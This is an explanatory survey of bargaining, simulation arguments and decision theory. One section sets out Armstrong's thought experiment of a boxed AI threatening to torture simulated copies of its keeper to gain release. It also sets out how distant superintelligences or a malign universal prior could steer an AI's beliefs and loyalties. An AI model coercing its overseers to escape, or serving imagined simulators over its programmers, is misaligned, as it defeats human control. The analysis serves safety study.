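If A demands 99, it gets 99 in the first case and a war worth 40 in the second, an average of about 84. If A demands 59, B accepts in both cases and A gets 59. A therefore does better to demand 99, even with a one-in-four risk of war. A has made no mistake in reasoning, and B's protests don't help, because a bluffing B would protest too.

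### Sending envoys who cannot return

The post spells out a procedure for human diplomats and remarks that the obvious scheme for emulations would be similar. With emulations, it would run roughly as follows:

1. B proposes a treaty, for example an equal split.
2. Each country copies a loyal and capable negotiator and gives the copy all its military secrets.
3. The two copies meet inside a computer with no connection to the outside world. They compare secrets and work out that A's chance of winning is 50%.
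4. They send out a single bit, a yes or no to the treaty.
5. The computer deletes them both, whatever the answer.

A's envoy now knows that fighting is worth only 40 to A, so it can accept the equal split, or any other treaty that gives A between 40 and 60. Nobody in A's government learns how to repair the weapon. Unlike the players in the two rooms, these envoys meet, so neither has to simulate the other.

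In the human version, each country trains a "suicide diplomat" in everything relevant to the dispute and instils enough nationalism to make the diplomat willing to die. The two diplomats meet on neutral ground lined with explosives, which go off after they send their answer or if the talks fail.

According to the post, this would fail because armies treat common soldiers as disposable, but brilliant diplomats are too valuable to lose. It discusses using drugs to erase the diplomats' memories instead of killing them with high explosives, but each country would then look for people who were resistant to the drugs.

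Losing the diplomats doesn't seem decisive, since a war would be far worse than the loss of even two exceptional people. Emulation has other advantages: the original negotiator stays at home, a country can send as many copies as it likes, and the envoys might be able to inspect each other's minds instead of relying on each other's word.

### Disclosure with conditions

DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) studied a similar problem mathematically in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*. In their example, a country can prove that its army is strong by admitting inspectors, but the inspectors will also learn which of two places is its weak point. Its rival would attack if it knew the weak point, but would not attack one of the two places at random, because it would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one.

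Suppose that in the dispute over the territory, such an attack would reduce B's payoff by 25. The best settlement B could hope for after an inspection is worth 60, which the attack would reduce to 35. Refusing the inspectors and fighting is worth 40, so B fights. Even a strong country therefore has a reason to stay silent about its strength. In other cases, being able to prove one's strength often solves the problem of private information, because the strong reveal themselves and everyone assumes the worst about those who stay silent.

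DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this by making disclosure conditional. Each player submits a device that determines what the player reveals and does, depending on the devices the others submit. B's device could be set to reveal B's secrets only if A's device commits A to an agreed split and to not exploiting the weak point. If one player submits any other device, the rest tell that player nothing and punish it. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem like Tennenholtz's for players with secrets. The players can sustain every outcome that nobody could improve on without making someone else worse off.

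They also turn the devices into programs by extending Oesterheld's method, in which a program cooperates with a small probability ε without looking at the other program. A cheat can exploit this, but at ε = 0.01 it gains at most about 2% of the highest payoff in the game.

Showing someone a program may also expose the secrets stored in it. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore suggest that AI agents could put copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies would read each other's code and report back only what the agents' devices allowed. If a copy tried to pass on anything that another agent's device had withheld, the box would delete its contents. This proposal closely resembles the meeting of the envoys, except that the agents also commit in advance to act on the result. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that no present human institution or AI system is capable of such transparency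 and commitment.

### Hosts, false briefings and leaks

If the side running the computer is dishonest, it could read the visiting envoy's memories, or restart the talks thousands of times until it found an argument that made the envoy give in.

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Carl Shulman proposed that hostile states could enforce treaties with joint inspection teams made up of emulations from each side. An open-source program would protect the team from tampering, and every inspector would check the incoming sensory data. As in the amnesia scheme, but without drugs, the system would regularly return the inspectors to an earlier saved state so that they could not use what they had seen to help attack the country they were inspecting. Each government would still need to know that the hardware was running the published program. Cryptographers have methods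 for computing a result jointly without any party revealing its inputs, which DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest might help. If such methods could handle the whole negotiation, no single host would be necessary.

Even an honest envoy may carry false information. B could make up a method of destroying the superweapon and convince its own negotiator that it works before making the copy. A's envoy might then read the copy's memories and find only sincere belief. The envoys could test the method against the weapon's design, if A had supplied the real one. A claim about the quality of an army, like Japan's in 1904, would be harder to test. DiGiovanni and Clifton's model rules this problem out by assuming that whatever a player discloses is true.

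The governments also have a motive to send stubborn envoys. Suppose A alters its emulation so that it refuses anything below 58. B's envoy is then better off accepting the remaining 42, since a war is worth only 40 to B. But if B has altered its envoy in the same way, the two demands add up to 116, and the countries go to war even though both envoys know the true odds.

A trusted AI mediator could replace the envoys, but it would not remove every such motive. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *defense favoured coordination design sketches* notes that parties will sometimes gain by misleading a mediator unless the mediator gives up many good deals. Systems built on the same AI model would also tend to fail in the same kinds of dispute.

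The single bit can reveal something too. A's envoy would have rejected an equal split if it had found that the weapon was safe, so A's leaders can infer from a yes that the weapon has a weakness, although not what it is. They could then postpone signing and search for it. Repeated meetings would be more dangerous, because A's envoy could follow a secret code, such as rejecting the treaty if the weakness is in the guidance system. Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to single out one possibility among a million. Shulman wanted his inspectors' messages to be short and public to prevent similar codes.

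### Is it wrong to delete an envoy?

If emulations are conscious, the procedure may kill two people each time. Shulman gives several reasons why an emulation might accept this. Some people think psychological continuity is what matters in survival, in which case being deleted and replaced by a copy from the night before is like forgetting an evening out. Others might see themselves as soldiers dying for their country, comforted that another copy would continue their life. In a 2009 survey that Shulman cites, more than a third of philosophers thought or leaned towards thinking that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought the person dies.

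The economist Robin Hanson expects this kind of deletion to become routine. In the future he describes in *The Age of Em*, most emulations are copies that exist only for one short task.

An emulation's consent to deletion is less reassuring because its makers deliberately produce it. The suicide diplomats are indoctrinated before they agree to die, and Shulman expects emulations' makers to use psychological methods to make them more willing to be deleted. An envoy might also change its mind inside the box, which would give it a reason to prolong the talks or to trade its country's interests for a chance of escape.

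Disposable minds could also make war more likely. Shulman imagines a state whose emulations care about the group and not about their own survival. Such a state could destroy an enemy with a first strike, even knowing that retaliation would kill 90% of its members, because it could soon replace them. In terms of the example, the state loses less by fighting. If each side lost 1 instead of 10, the range of acceptable deals would shrink from 40–60 to 49–51, and a much smaller misjudgement would be enough to start a war.

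### Deals that nobody can enforce

After the envoys agree to a treaty, their governments still have to keep it. Fearon showed that doubt about whether the other side will keep an agreement can cause a war even when neither side has secrets.

Suppose the territory yields 100 a year, and both countries value each year's yield at 90% of the previous year's, so the total is worth 1,000 today. A has an even chance of winning a war now, but its chance will rise to 80% next year and stay there. A war costs B 100, so fighting now is worth 500 − 100 = 400 to B. If B waits, A can offer it at most this year's entire yield. From next year on, A will be strong enough to demand 90 a year and leave B only 10. Waiting is therefore worth at most 190 to B, so B attacks. A permanent equal split would have given each side 500, but A cannot convince B that it would honor the agreement.

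### The value handshake

Two superintelligences might be able to solve this problem in a way that states can't, by agreeing to merge into one that pursues a weighted mix of their goals. This agreement is called a value handshake. After the merger, neither party would exist separately to break it.

In *The Hour I First Believed*, Scott Alexander imagines a human-made AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips and an alien AI that wants to turn it into thumbtacks. Both know that the paperclip AI would have a 60% chance of winning a war, so they rewrite themselves as a single AI that makes paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix. This saves the resources they would have put into weapons. It also avoids the risk that the winner would be left too weak to resist a third party, or that the loser would destroy everything out of spite or desperation.

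Alexander argues that a merger would use the universe better than dividing it, because some resources may suit paperclips and others thumbtacks. It would also present a united front to outsiders. Suppose, for example, that there are 100 units of matter and that a war would destroy a fifth of everything. Each of the first 50 units can make either two paperclips or one thumbtack, and each of the other 50 can make either one paperclip or two thumbtacks.

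| | Paperclips | Thumbtacks |
|---|---|---|
| War (average result) | 72 | 48 |
| Each AI gets its 60% or 40% share of both kinds of matter | 90 | 60 |
| The same division, followed by a swap of 20 units | 110 | 80 |
| Merger that makes a 60–40 mix | 112.5 | 75 |

Both AIs do 25% better by merging than by dividing the matter and keeping their shares. Much of this advantage disappears if they can trade after the division, and the thumbtack AI would prefer trading to merging. The case for merging therefore depends partly on how difficult it would be to trade.

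Wei Dai made this comparison ten years before Alexander's essay, in a mailing-list post titled *trade or merge?* (2008). Dai pointed out that companies that want to cooperate can trade or merge. If they trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss opportunities because each side knows things that the other does not. A merger avoids some of these problems but makes it harder to ensure that everyone in the company acts in its owners' interests. Dai thought that merging might be much more attractive for AIs, which could create a third AI to serve both their goals. His later post, *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, argued that AIs would probably find it much easier than humans to coordinate, for example by merging.

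The merged AI's goal needs careful wording. If all matter is equally good for making both products, and the AI tries to maximise 0.6 times the number of paperclips plus 0.4 times the number of thumbtacks, it will make only paperclips, because each one counts for more. To get a 60–40 mix, the two AIs have to specify the shares of output in that goal.

Alexander also assumes that the two AIs agree on the odds, which A and B could not do. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) examined how one agent should serve parties with different beliefs. If the parties' beliefs are the same, a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi implies that the agent should maximise a weighted sum of their goals with fixed weights. If their beliefs differ, Critch and Russell prove that the weights should shift over time towards the party whose predictions turn out better.

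Suppose A and B were AIs that merged with equal weights and then tested the superweapon. A gives it an 80% chance of surviving the test, and B gives it 50%. If it survives, the ratio of A's weight to B's becomes 80 to 50, so A's rises to about 62%. If it fails, the ratio becomes 20 to 50, so B's rises to about 71%. Before the test, each side expects its own weight to average about 55%. They can therefore merge without first settling who is right, and B doesn't have to reveal its method while A can still use it against B.

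The two AIs would still have to verify that the merger was genuine, since either could supply fake code, as in the program games, or hide some of its resources. They might build the new AI together at a site they both monitored and transfer their resources to it in small steps, so neither had to rely on the other's description of itself. This would protect them against fake code, but not against hidden resources.

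## Can an AI coerce someone by simulating copies of them?

Stuart Armstrong posted the thought experiment *The AI in a box boxes you* on LessWrong on 2 February 2010. In it, a boxed AI can only compute and exchange text. It threatens to torture several million simulated copies of its keeper, Dave, for what will feel like a thousand years each, unless he releases it. When Dave doesn't care, the AI adds that each copy will start in exactly his situation of five minutes ago and relive what has happened since, and that it will torture only the copies that refuse to release it. Dave still doesn't care, so the AI asks how sure he is that he is outside the box. LessWrong's *AI Boxing (Containment)* page lists 391 comments on the post.

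In *The Hour I First Believed*, Scott Alexander named this tactic simulation capture, which means coercing or attracting an agent by running so many copies of it that it is probably one of them. Alexander's AI has already made its copies, whereas Armstrong's only says that it will. One of Armstrong's readers found the future tense reassuring, but a copy reliving the conversation would hear the same words.

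### Is Dave probably a copy?

If there are a million copies and Dave is equally likely to be any of the listeners, his chance of being the original is 1 in 1,000,001. The philosopher Adam Elga had already defended this way of counting in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*. In his thought experiment, Dr. Evil is about to destroy the Earth from a base on the moon when he receives a message from the Philosophy Defense Force, which never lies. The Force tells him that it has built a duplicate of him in a replica of his base, and will torture the duplicate unless he surrenders within ten minutes. The duplicate is reading the same message. Elga concludes that Dr. Evil should think he is as likely to be the duplicate as the original, and should surrender.

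Elga supports the equal odds with an argument about a coin. Suppose researchers duplicate a man named Al overnight and toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads. On heads they wake only Al, and on tails only the duplicate. Elga says whoever wakes has learned nothing about the coin and should still give heads a 10% probability. The odds of "heads, and I am Al" against "tails, and I am the duplicate" are therefore 1 to 9. Elga argues these odds should be the same if the researchers wake both men. If each man then gives probability a to being Al, the odds are 0.1a to 0.9(1 − a). These equal 1 to 9 only when a is one half.

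A critic can reject the step about the coin by arguing that someone who trusts his memory of being Al would treat waking up as proof of heads. Elga answers that the duplicate would have the same memory and be just as confident, but wrong. Weatherson (2005), in *Should we respond to evil with indifference?*, objects that principles of this kind usually confuse risk with uncertainty. On his view, having no idea which of two people you are is different from knowing the odds are even.

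Elga's principle divides probability equally among people who exist in the same world, but it doesn't determine how likely that world is. This matters for Dave because, while Dr. Evil knows that his duplicate exists, Dave has only the AI's word that his copies do. If Dave thinks there is a 1% chance that the AI is telling the truth, he can reasonably put his chance of being a copy at about 1%. Some philosophers would instead give more weight to possibilities that contain more people in Dave's position. By that method, the same 1% makes Dave 99.99% likely to be a copy, and the AI could overcome his remaining doubts by claiming to have made more copies. In Vice's *How a Superintelligent AI Could Convince You That You're a Simulation*, the AI claims to have simulated a trillion people and promises endless euphoria to those who open the box.

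### What the odds leave out

Accurate copies of Dave all make the same choice as the original. If Dave's reasoning leads him to release the AI, the original releases it too, and the AI is certain to escape. This holds even if Dave is almost certainly a copy, for whom releasing the AI looks almost harmless because his decision opens only a simulated box.

How much this matters depends on what Dave cares about and how he makes decisions. Count the torture of one person as 1 unit of harm, and suppose that the AI's escape would do 10,000 units of harm to the outside world. (An AI that killed everyone would presumably do far more, but the smaller figure shows more clearly where the verdicts differ.)

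- **A selfish Dave** compares near-certain torture with a tiny chance of being the original and suffering from the escape. Even if the escape would cost the original 10 units, the expected cost of releasing the AI is only about 0.00001. He releases it.
- **A Dave who cares about himself and the outside world, but not about the other copies,** will release the AI if he follows CDT. He treats the others' choices as fixed, so the expected harm of releasing it is 10,000 ÷ 1,000,001, or about 0.01. An EDT Dave recognises that if he releases the AI, so does the original. He refuses, because 10,000 is worse than 1.
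- **A Dave who cares about everyone, including the copies,** compares a million tortures with 10,000 units of harm. If he takes the threat as given, he releases the AI.
- **A Dave who chooses a policy in advance** asks which rule would have been best before he knew whether any AI would threaten him. If he would give in, an AI that can predict him has every reason to make the threat. If he would refuse, only an AI that misjudged him or did not care would make it. Let m be the chance of meeting such an AI. Refusing then costs m × 1,000,000, which is less than 10,000 if m is below 1%.

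| Dave cares about | He chooses by | Harm if he refuses | Harm if he releases | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Himself | CDT or EDT | 1 | 0.00001 | Release |
| Himself and the world | CDT | 1 | 0.01 | Release |
| Himself and the world | EDT | 1 | 10,000 | Refuse |
| Everyone, including copies | EDT | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | Release |
| Everyone, including copies | Policy | 1,000,000 × m | 10,000 | Refuse if m < 1% |

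The selfish Dave's answer also depends on when he gives it. An hour earlier, he knew he was the original. If he cared only about his original body, he would have wanted to commit then to refusing, because the AI cannot torture anyone outside the box.

If Dave cares about everyone, the threat can work even when he is certain he is the original, because the copies are hostages and the AI can always add more. Wei Dai pointed out in the discussion of Armstrong's post that this could be a general weakness of AIs designed to care about people. A hostile AI could threaten them with the torture of simulated people, but that threat would not work on an AI whose only goal was to make paperclips.

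### Switching the AI off

Yudkowsky replied to Armstrong that he would always press the reset button. He did not expect to stop the torture in time, but he argued that any AI able to simulate him would know that he would press the button, and so would have no reason to threaten him. This reply depends on the AI predicting him correctly. Another reader suggested that the AI could simulate people very like Yudkowsky who would not press the button. That would not make him doubt that he was the original, but it would still give him a reason to worry about the simulated people.

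Dai replied that if Dave is the original, the AI may already have tortured the copies, or spared them, according to what it predicted he would do. Pressing the button would then prevent any further torture but could not undo what the AI had already done. This gives the threat the same structure as Newcomb's problem. A CDT keeper who is sure of being the original loses nothing by pressing the button. For an EDT keeper, pressing it is evidence that the copies have been tortured. A keeper with a policy of pressing the button can accept this bad news, because the policy was meant to make the AI expect failure before it began.

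Several readers thought the AI would be bluffing. Once Dave has refused, torturing the copies would take computing time that the AI could use for its next escape attempt. The AI would also have trouble proving that the copies exist, since Dave would suspect that any proof from a much cleverer mind was a trick. One reader argued that if the AI really had Dave in its power, it would torture him immediately, because hardly anyone could hold out for ten seconds. But the original Dave would feel none of this pain, so a copy in agony would no longer resemble him, and its surrender would not make him open the box.

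Dave could also fight back with copies of his own. One reader proposed promising that a future friendly AI would simulate Dave's situation many times and reward every copy that refused, starting with a surprise party. If there were 100 million of these copies against the boxed AI's million, a Dave who refused would have less than a 1% chance of torture. Elga had seen that Dr. Evil could likewise prepare hundreds of copies of his own brain for torture if they surrendered. The Defense Force could respond with thousands, and Dr. Evil with millions. Elga was uncomfortable with the idea that the fate of the Earth might depend on such a "brain race".

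### Could the AI make the copies?

A computer small enough to keep in a box may not be able to run a million human minds. It is also unclear how the AI could learn what is in Dave's brain from text exchanges alone. One reader compared this to squeezing a high-definition film into a few hundred bytes. Another answered that the AI could resolve to carry out the threat later if it ever escaped by some other route, since it would then have more computing power.

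The AI might also use rough copies and invent whatever it did not know. A simulated Dave might not notice that his memories were false, since he would have no real Dave to compare himself with. But rough copies weaken the threat. Elga's principle applies only to people whose experiences are indistinguishable, so it no longer gives Dave odds of a million to one. The copies may also choose differently from the original, in which case frightening them wouldn't help the AI.

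The threat also requires the copies to be conscious. If no computer program can feel anything, Dave can infer from his own experience that he is the original. Uncertainty about whether programs can be conscious affects him in the same way as uncertainty about the AI's honesty.

Alexander suggested a stronger reading of simulation capture that depends on a theory of personal identity. Perhaps two identical minds are one stream of consciousness running in two places. An AI that ran a million exact copies of Dave would then spread his consciousness across them. It could separate the copies from the original by making them slightly different, keeping 99.9999% of him inside the box. A commenter on Alexander's essay objected that this gives consciousness strange powers. Building an exact replica of you on the moon would instantly put half your consciousness there, and building and destroying replicas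 near another star might even allow faster-than-light signals.

Alexey Turchin, a writer on life extension, has proposed using the same idea to rescue people. If a copy of a person is as much that person as the original is, a benevolent AI could create many copies of the next moment in a suffering person's life, with the pain removed. With 999 such copies, the sufferer would have a 99.9% chance of finding that the pain had stopped. Someone who thinks that a person's future depends on physical or psychological continuity would object that the copies are 999 other people and that the sufferer is still in pain.

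Armstrong's version doesn't need this theory. Dave may be definitely one person or another and still not know which.

### Coercing an AI from a distance

Similar reasoning might work better on an AI than on a person, since an AI's code is easier to copy than a brain. Yudkowsky describes the danger in Arbital's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI*, an article on a website for explaining technical ideas. Suppose we build an AI to do what its programmers want. It receives keystrokes, infers that programmers typed them, and tries to work out what those programmers would wish. A superintelligence far away, with no means of contacting our AI, could influence it in four steps:

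1. The superintelligence works out that AIs like ours probably exist.
2. It simulates a great many of them, and arranges for something it controls to produce the keystrokes.
3. Our AI reasons that such a superintelligence probably exists and has done this, and that it is therefore probably one of the simulated AIs.
4. Our AI tries to please whoever is behind the keystrokes in the simulation, instead of its real programmers.

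The attack works through our AI's own reasoning about the superintelligence, without any signal reaching our AI. Arbital lists three conditions for the attack to work. Our AI must reason about what causes its observations, it must expect distant superintelligences to have both a motive and a decision theory that recognises this kind of influence, and its goals must depend on its beliefs about its surroundings. The superintelligence might gain control of everything our AI would otherwise have controlled, and running the simulations would take far fewer resources than it gained. It would gain even more if it could make our AI expect simulations without running them.

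Arbital credits the AI researcher Paul Christiano with noticing the problem, and Rolf Nelson with an earlier proposal for a friendly AI to use simulations to influence a hostile one. Christiano declined to have the attack named after him, saying that several other people had probably thought of it too.

The article recommends that AIs with limited tasks not think about distant superintelligences. It also suggests alarms to detect such thinking, and a check that uses a direct input, such as a switch, and so works whatever the AI believes about its surroundings. Christiano thought it was futile to try to stop a sophisticated AI from considering something humans can imagine, but he was more optimistic about correcting its mistakes. An AI that occasionally mistook reality for a simulation would make a limited number of errors, although they could be serious if many systems made them at once.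 An AI that was 99.999% sure of being in a simulation might make tens of thousands of errors. Christiano regarded that as a failure of learning, since the AI should have stopped expecting to be in a simulation after being wrong a hundred times.

One reply to Christiano was that the AI might be right. If the superintelligence really had run millions of simulations, methods for removing false beliefs would not remove the AI's belief. Christiano, however, rejected the assumption that an AI should consider itself equally likely to be any of the observers who resemble it. The disagreement therefore depends partly on the principle Elga used in his argument about Dr. Evil.

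A predictive AI could be vulnerable even if it had no goals. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) considers systems that users steer by asking what would follow from an imagined event. The danger grows as the event becomes less likely. Suppose the system assigns a 1 in 10,000 chance to being in a simulation, and a user asks about an event with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of happening in the real world. If a tenth of simulations would include the event, it is about ten times as likely to be simulated as real. The system might then predict that the simulation's operators will suddenly alter the world, or make whatever other prediction those operators wanted.

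### The universal prior

Christiano also argued that an idealised method of prediction would be open to this kind of influence. A prior is the set of probabilities a reasoner assigns before seeing any evidence. The method uses the universal prior, or Solomonoff prior, which is based on every computer program that could have produced the reasoner's observations. A program n bits long has a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves its weight. The reasoner discards programs that don't match the observations so far and uses the weights of the rest to predict what comes next. If only two programs remain, a 100-bit one that predicts 0 and a 103-bit one that predicts 1, the probability of 0 is 8/9.

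Mark Xu explains Christiano's argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. Suppose that we use the universal prior to predict what someone will type next. One program that matches the observations simulates our whole universe and picks out that person's typing. Another simulates a different and simpler universe, whose inhabitants are simulating ours. The second might be shorter, because the prior counts only a program's length and ignores how long it takes to run. The inhabitants could then gain influence over us as follows:

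1. They discover that their physics is simple enough for their universe to have a large weight in the prior.
2. They work out where other civilisations might use the prior to make important decisions.
3. They arrange events in their own universe so that the program's output matches our observations, and its predictions earn our trust.
4. When we face a decision they care about, they change the output to push us towards the choice they want.

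Xu guesses that 10 to 1,000 bytes would be enough to specify a simple universe containing intelligent life. Its inhabitants could gain a factor of a billion, equivalent to about 30 bits of program length, by targeting only the one civilisation in a million whose version of the prior favoured them and the one decision in a thousand that was important. Their program would not need extra instructions for deceiving us at the right moment, because the deception would follow from the inhabitants' own goals.

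The inhabitants may not be able to control the program's output. *Response to "What does the universal prior actually look like?"* argues that the rules for what a program prints can be separate from the rules of the world it simulates, and that nothing inside that world would reveal the printing rules. In one example, a program has 80 printing instructions with three possibilities for each, so the inhabitants would have no evidence for choosing among 3⁸⁰ combinations, or more than 10³⁸.

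Christiano replied that the inhabitants could try many methods at once, including extreme physics experiments, patterns of matter the size of stars, and a quadrillion cameras. Most would fail, he said, but the honest program has a similar problem, since it must pick out one camera on Earth from everything in our universe. He thought a civilisation trying to be noticed would be easier to pick out than an arbitrary camera. His critic answered that trying does not help people who have no idea which of their actions matter. The inhabitants would also face a version of the regress from the two rooms, because the prior they are trying to predict includes simulations of themselves.

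*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) points out that no scientist or AI could use the universal prior, because no computer can calculate it. The prior depends on the choice of programming language, though different versions converge as the data accumulate. A computable alternative, the speed prior, gives less weight to slow programs, which should include those that have to simulate the whole history of a universe. But Xu notes that a fast enough civilisation might still dominate.

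David Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, argues that Christiano's case does not need the universal prior. Vanessa Kosoy, reviewing Xu's post, argues that the danger applies to any sufficiently powerful AI that prefers simple explanations of its own observations and can reason about which civilisations might be simulating it. In Kosoy's illustration, wizards summon a godlike being to save their world. The being wonders why it is itself and not a milkmaid, concludes that someone is probably simulating it, and starts to serve the simulators.

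A commenter replied that people don't reason like this, and that no theory about other universes would persuade him to stab his family. Kosoy answered that people have done terrible things because they expected heaven or hell. The commenter also suggested that an AI could stop and ask for guidance whenever its motives conflicted. Kosoy thought an AI that stopped for every small conflict would never do anything, while one that tolerated some conflict could still fall for a simulation that seemed overwhelmingly likely.

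Cole Wyeth came to take the argument more seriously, though with many reservations, in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*. Wyeth argued that the universal prior does not account for the reasoner itself running on a computer inside the world it is predicting, and that an attacker might exploit this. A commenter on the post proposed a defence like Yudkowsky's reset button. If simulators try to influence only reasoners who would do what they want, a reasoner can protect itself by adopting a policy of never complying. Another commenter asked how such a reasoner would know what situation it is in, since it needs that knowledge before it can choose a policy, and the knowledge comes from the prior that the simulators are trying to manipulate.

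## Should an agent refuse every threat?

Yudkowsky's plan to press the reset button follows a general rule, adopted by many rationalists, of accepting offers that benefit both sides and ignoring blackmail. In the 2010 discussion of Armstrong's boxed AI, Yudkowsky called this rule obviously correct but did not know how to derive it, because the derivation depended on parts of timeless and updateless decision theory that nobody had worked out. Another participant remembered a whiteboard note that the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's research organisation, "does NOT negotiate with counterfactual terrorists".

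*Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* (2025) quotes a later justification by Yudkowsky, who compares an agent to a rock. He argues that an agent that does worse than a rock should behave like one, unless its opponent is willing to accept a loss to punish particular ways of deciding. In his view, an agent benefits from being able to respond to offers but not from being able to respond to threats.

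Suppose that in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, A also has a bomb that would give both players −100. A threatens to use it unless B cooperates while A defects. If B gives in, A gets 15 and B gets 0. If B were a rock with "defect" painted on it, A would have to choose between getting 1 by defecting and −100 by using the bomb. A would defect, and the rock would get 1. But the rock would also get only 1 from a partner who would have rewarded cooperation with 10. The ideal agent therefore responds to the partner's offer but ignores the bomb threat.

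### Mechanical blackmail

Yudkowsky and Soares use a case called mechanical blackmail to show how FDT resists threats. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and her victim. She has written a program that will publish it, costing each of them $1,000,000. Once the program is running, she cannot stop it, and it will stop only if the victim pays $1,000 within 24 hours. She predicts the victim perfectly and starts the program only if she expects payment. The victim then learns by letter that the program is running.

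Agents that follow causal or evidential decision theory (CDT or EDT) pay the blackmailer, because losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. She knows this, so she targets them. Both kinds of agent would have paid beforehand for a device that made them unable to give in.

An FDT agent considers what would follow if its decision procedure produced each answer. If the answer were "pay", the blackmailer would predict this, send the letter and collect $1,000. If it were "refuse", she would predict that and never start the program. The agent therefore refuses, even after receiving the letter.

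If the blackmailer predicts perfectly, an agent who would refuse never receives the letter. Some LessWrong commenters concluded that it makes no sense to ask what the recipient should do. The question is easier to answer if the blackmailer mispredicts with some probability e, whatever the victim's policy. A victim who would pay then receives the letter with probability 1 − e and loses $1,000 × (1 − e) on average. A victim who would refuse receives it with probability e and loses $1,000,000 × e on average. Refusing is better only if e is below 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1%.

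| Blackmailer's error rate | Average loss from a policy of paying | Average loss from a policy of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $999.90 | $100 |
| 0.1% | $999 | $1,000 |
| 1% | $990 | $10,000 |
| 10% | $900 | $100,000 |

Yudkowsky and Soares assume that a payer always receives the letter, so FDT pays only if the error rate is above 1 in 1,000. At an error rate of 0.09%, a refuser loses $900 on average, less than the payer's $1,000, so FDT refuses. They add that FDT pays at a rate of 0.011%, but a refuser would then lose only $110 on average, so they presumably meant 0.11%.

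More generally, if the blackmailer demands D and threatens harm H, refusing is the better policy when her error rate e is below D ÷ (D + H). If the threatened harm is $1,000,000, a demand for $500,000 is worth refusing if she errs less than a third of the time. For a demand of $1, she would have to err less than once in a million. Refusal is therefore hardest to justify when the demand is small and the threatened harm is large. FDT does not support refusing every threat, and an agent following it would pay the $1,000 to a human blackmailer who misjudges one victim in a hundred.

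An agent may also refuse because a blackmailer who has succeeded once may come back and demand more, until the victim has nothing left. A CDT agent can foresee this, so it may refuse the first demand without relying on any theory about predictors.

One commenter suggested refusing at random, just often enough to make blackmail unprofitable. The blackmailer gains $1,000 if the victim pays and loses $1,000,000 if the victim refuses, so she loses money on average if victims refuse more than once in 1,001 times. Refusing once in 1,000 times would therefore deter her. If a blackmail letter came anyway, the victim would lose about $1,999 on average, while someone who always refuses would lose $1,000,000. The method requires a source of randomness that the blackmailer cannot predict.

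Refusal works this well only because carrying out the threat would ruin the blackmailer too. If publishing the information cost her just $10, victims would have to refuse more than 99% of the time to deter her. The strategist Daniel Ellsberg stressed the importance of the threatener's own losses in a 1959 lecture, *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*. Threats are usually somewhat implausible because carrying them out hurts the threatener, who has to make them plausible enough to work.

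EDT agents are also vulnerable to a trick that involves no threat. In Yudkowsky and Soares's example, a homeowner has heard a rumour of termites that would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor who knows the truth sends her a letter only if either there are no termites and she will pay $1,000, or there are termites and she will not pay. An EDT agent who receives the letter pays, because paying would prove that the house has no termites. But her policy affects whether she receives the letter, not whether she has termites. If the chance of termites is 10%, a policy of paying costs an extra $900 on average and prevents no damage. CDT and FDT agents both refuse.

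### The philosophers' objections

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the FDT paper for a journal that rejected it, and later published his criticisms in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He imagines a person who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible, and the victim is certain never to be in a similar situation again. Schwarz thinks it would be insane not to pay. People who refuse may receive fewer threats, but this person has already received one. By the formula above, FDT would refuse only if the blackmailer erred less than about once in a million cases, but Schwarz can stipulate that she is this accurate.

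Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises. Yudkowsky and Soares argue from results instead, saying that FDT agents end up richer. Schwarz replies that this depends on how one measures success. Among people who have already received the letter, those who pay do better. Those who would refuse do better only if the comparison includes people who never received one. Even then, the result depends on the environment, since someone might punish agents for following FDT.

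Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no theory can win in every problem. They claim that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in fair problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what the agent does in that problem. Blackmail is fair in this sense if the blackmailer cares only whether her victim will pay, but not if she punishes people for holding a theory. But they have no formal definition of fairness. In a game where anyone who acts like a copy of a particular FDT agent is punished, the outcome depends only on behaviour, yet that agent can never win.

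In one of Schwarz's counterexamples, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would still rather exist miserably than not exist. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If following FDT meant staying childless, the man would probably not have been born, so under FDT he should have children. A CDT agent in his position stays childless and happy. A defender of FDT could answer that a family of CDT agents would have died out a generation earlier, but the man already exists, whatever he chooses.

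Schwarz suggests another way to build an agent that resists blackmail: change what it wants. A CDT agent with enough pride would rather be ruined along with the blackmailer than submit. A blackmailer who can predict this will leave the agent alone, just as she would an FDT agent. Similarly, a prisoner who cared about her copy's sentence as much as her own would cooperate with it. This approach avoids a technical difficulty with FDT, which requires agents to imagine a mathematical function giving an output that it does not give. That supposition is a contradiction, from which anything follows in ordinary logic, and Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they lack a general method for deciding what else would change if the output were different.

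MacAskill (2019) offers a starker case in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. The last person in the universe must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn the person to death if they take it, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor put the bomb there because she expected the person to choose the right box, and she left a note saying so. If she had expected the person to choose the left box, she would have put no bomb in it. Her error rate is one in a trillion trillion, so FDT recommends the left box.

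FDT's advice to choose left makes sense as a policy. Even if the person values survival at a quadrillion dollars, a policy of choosing left costs only a billionth of a dollar on average, while a policy of choosing right costs $100. But this person can see the bomb, and MacAskill considers FDT's advice worse than the strangest recommendations of CDT or EDT.

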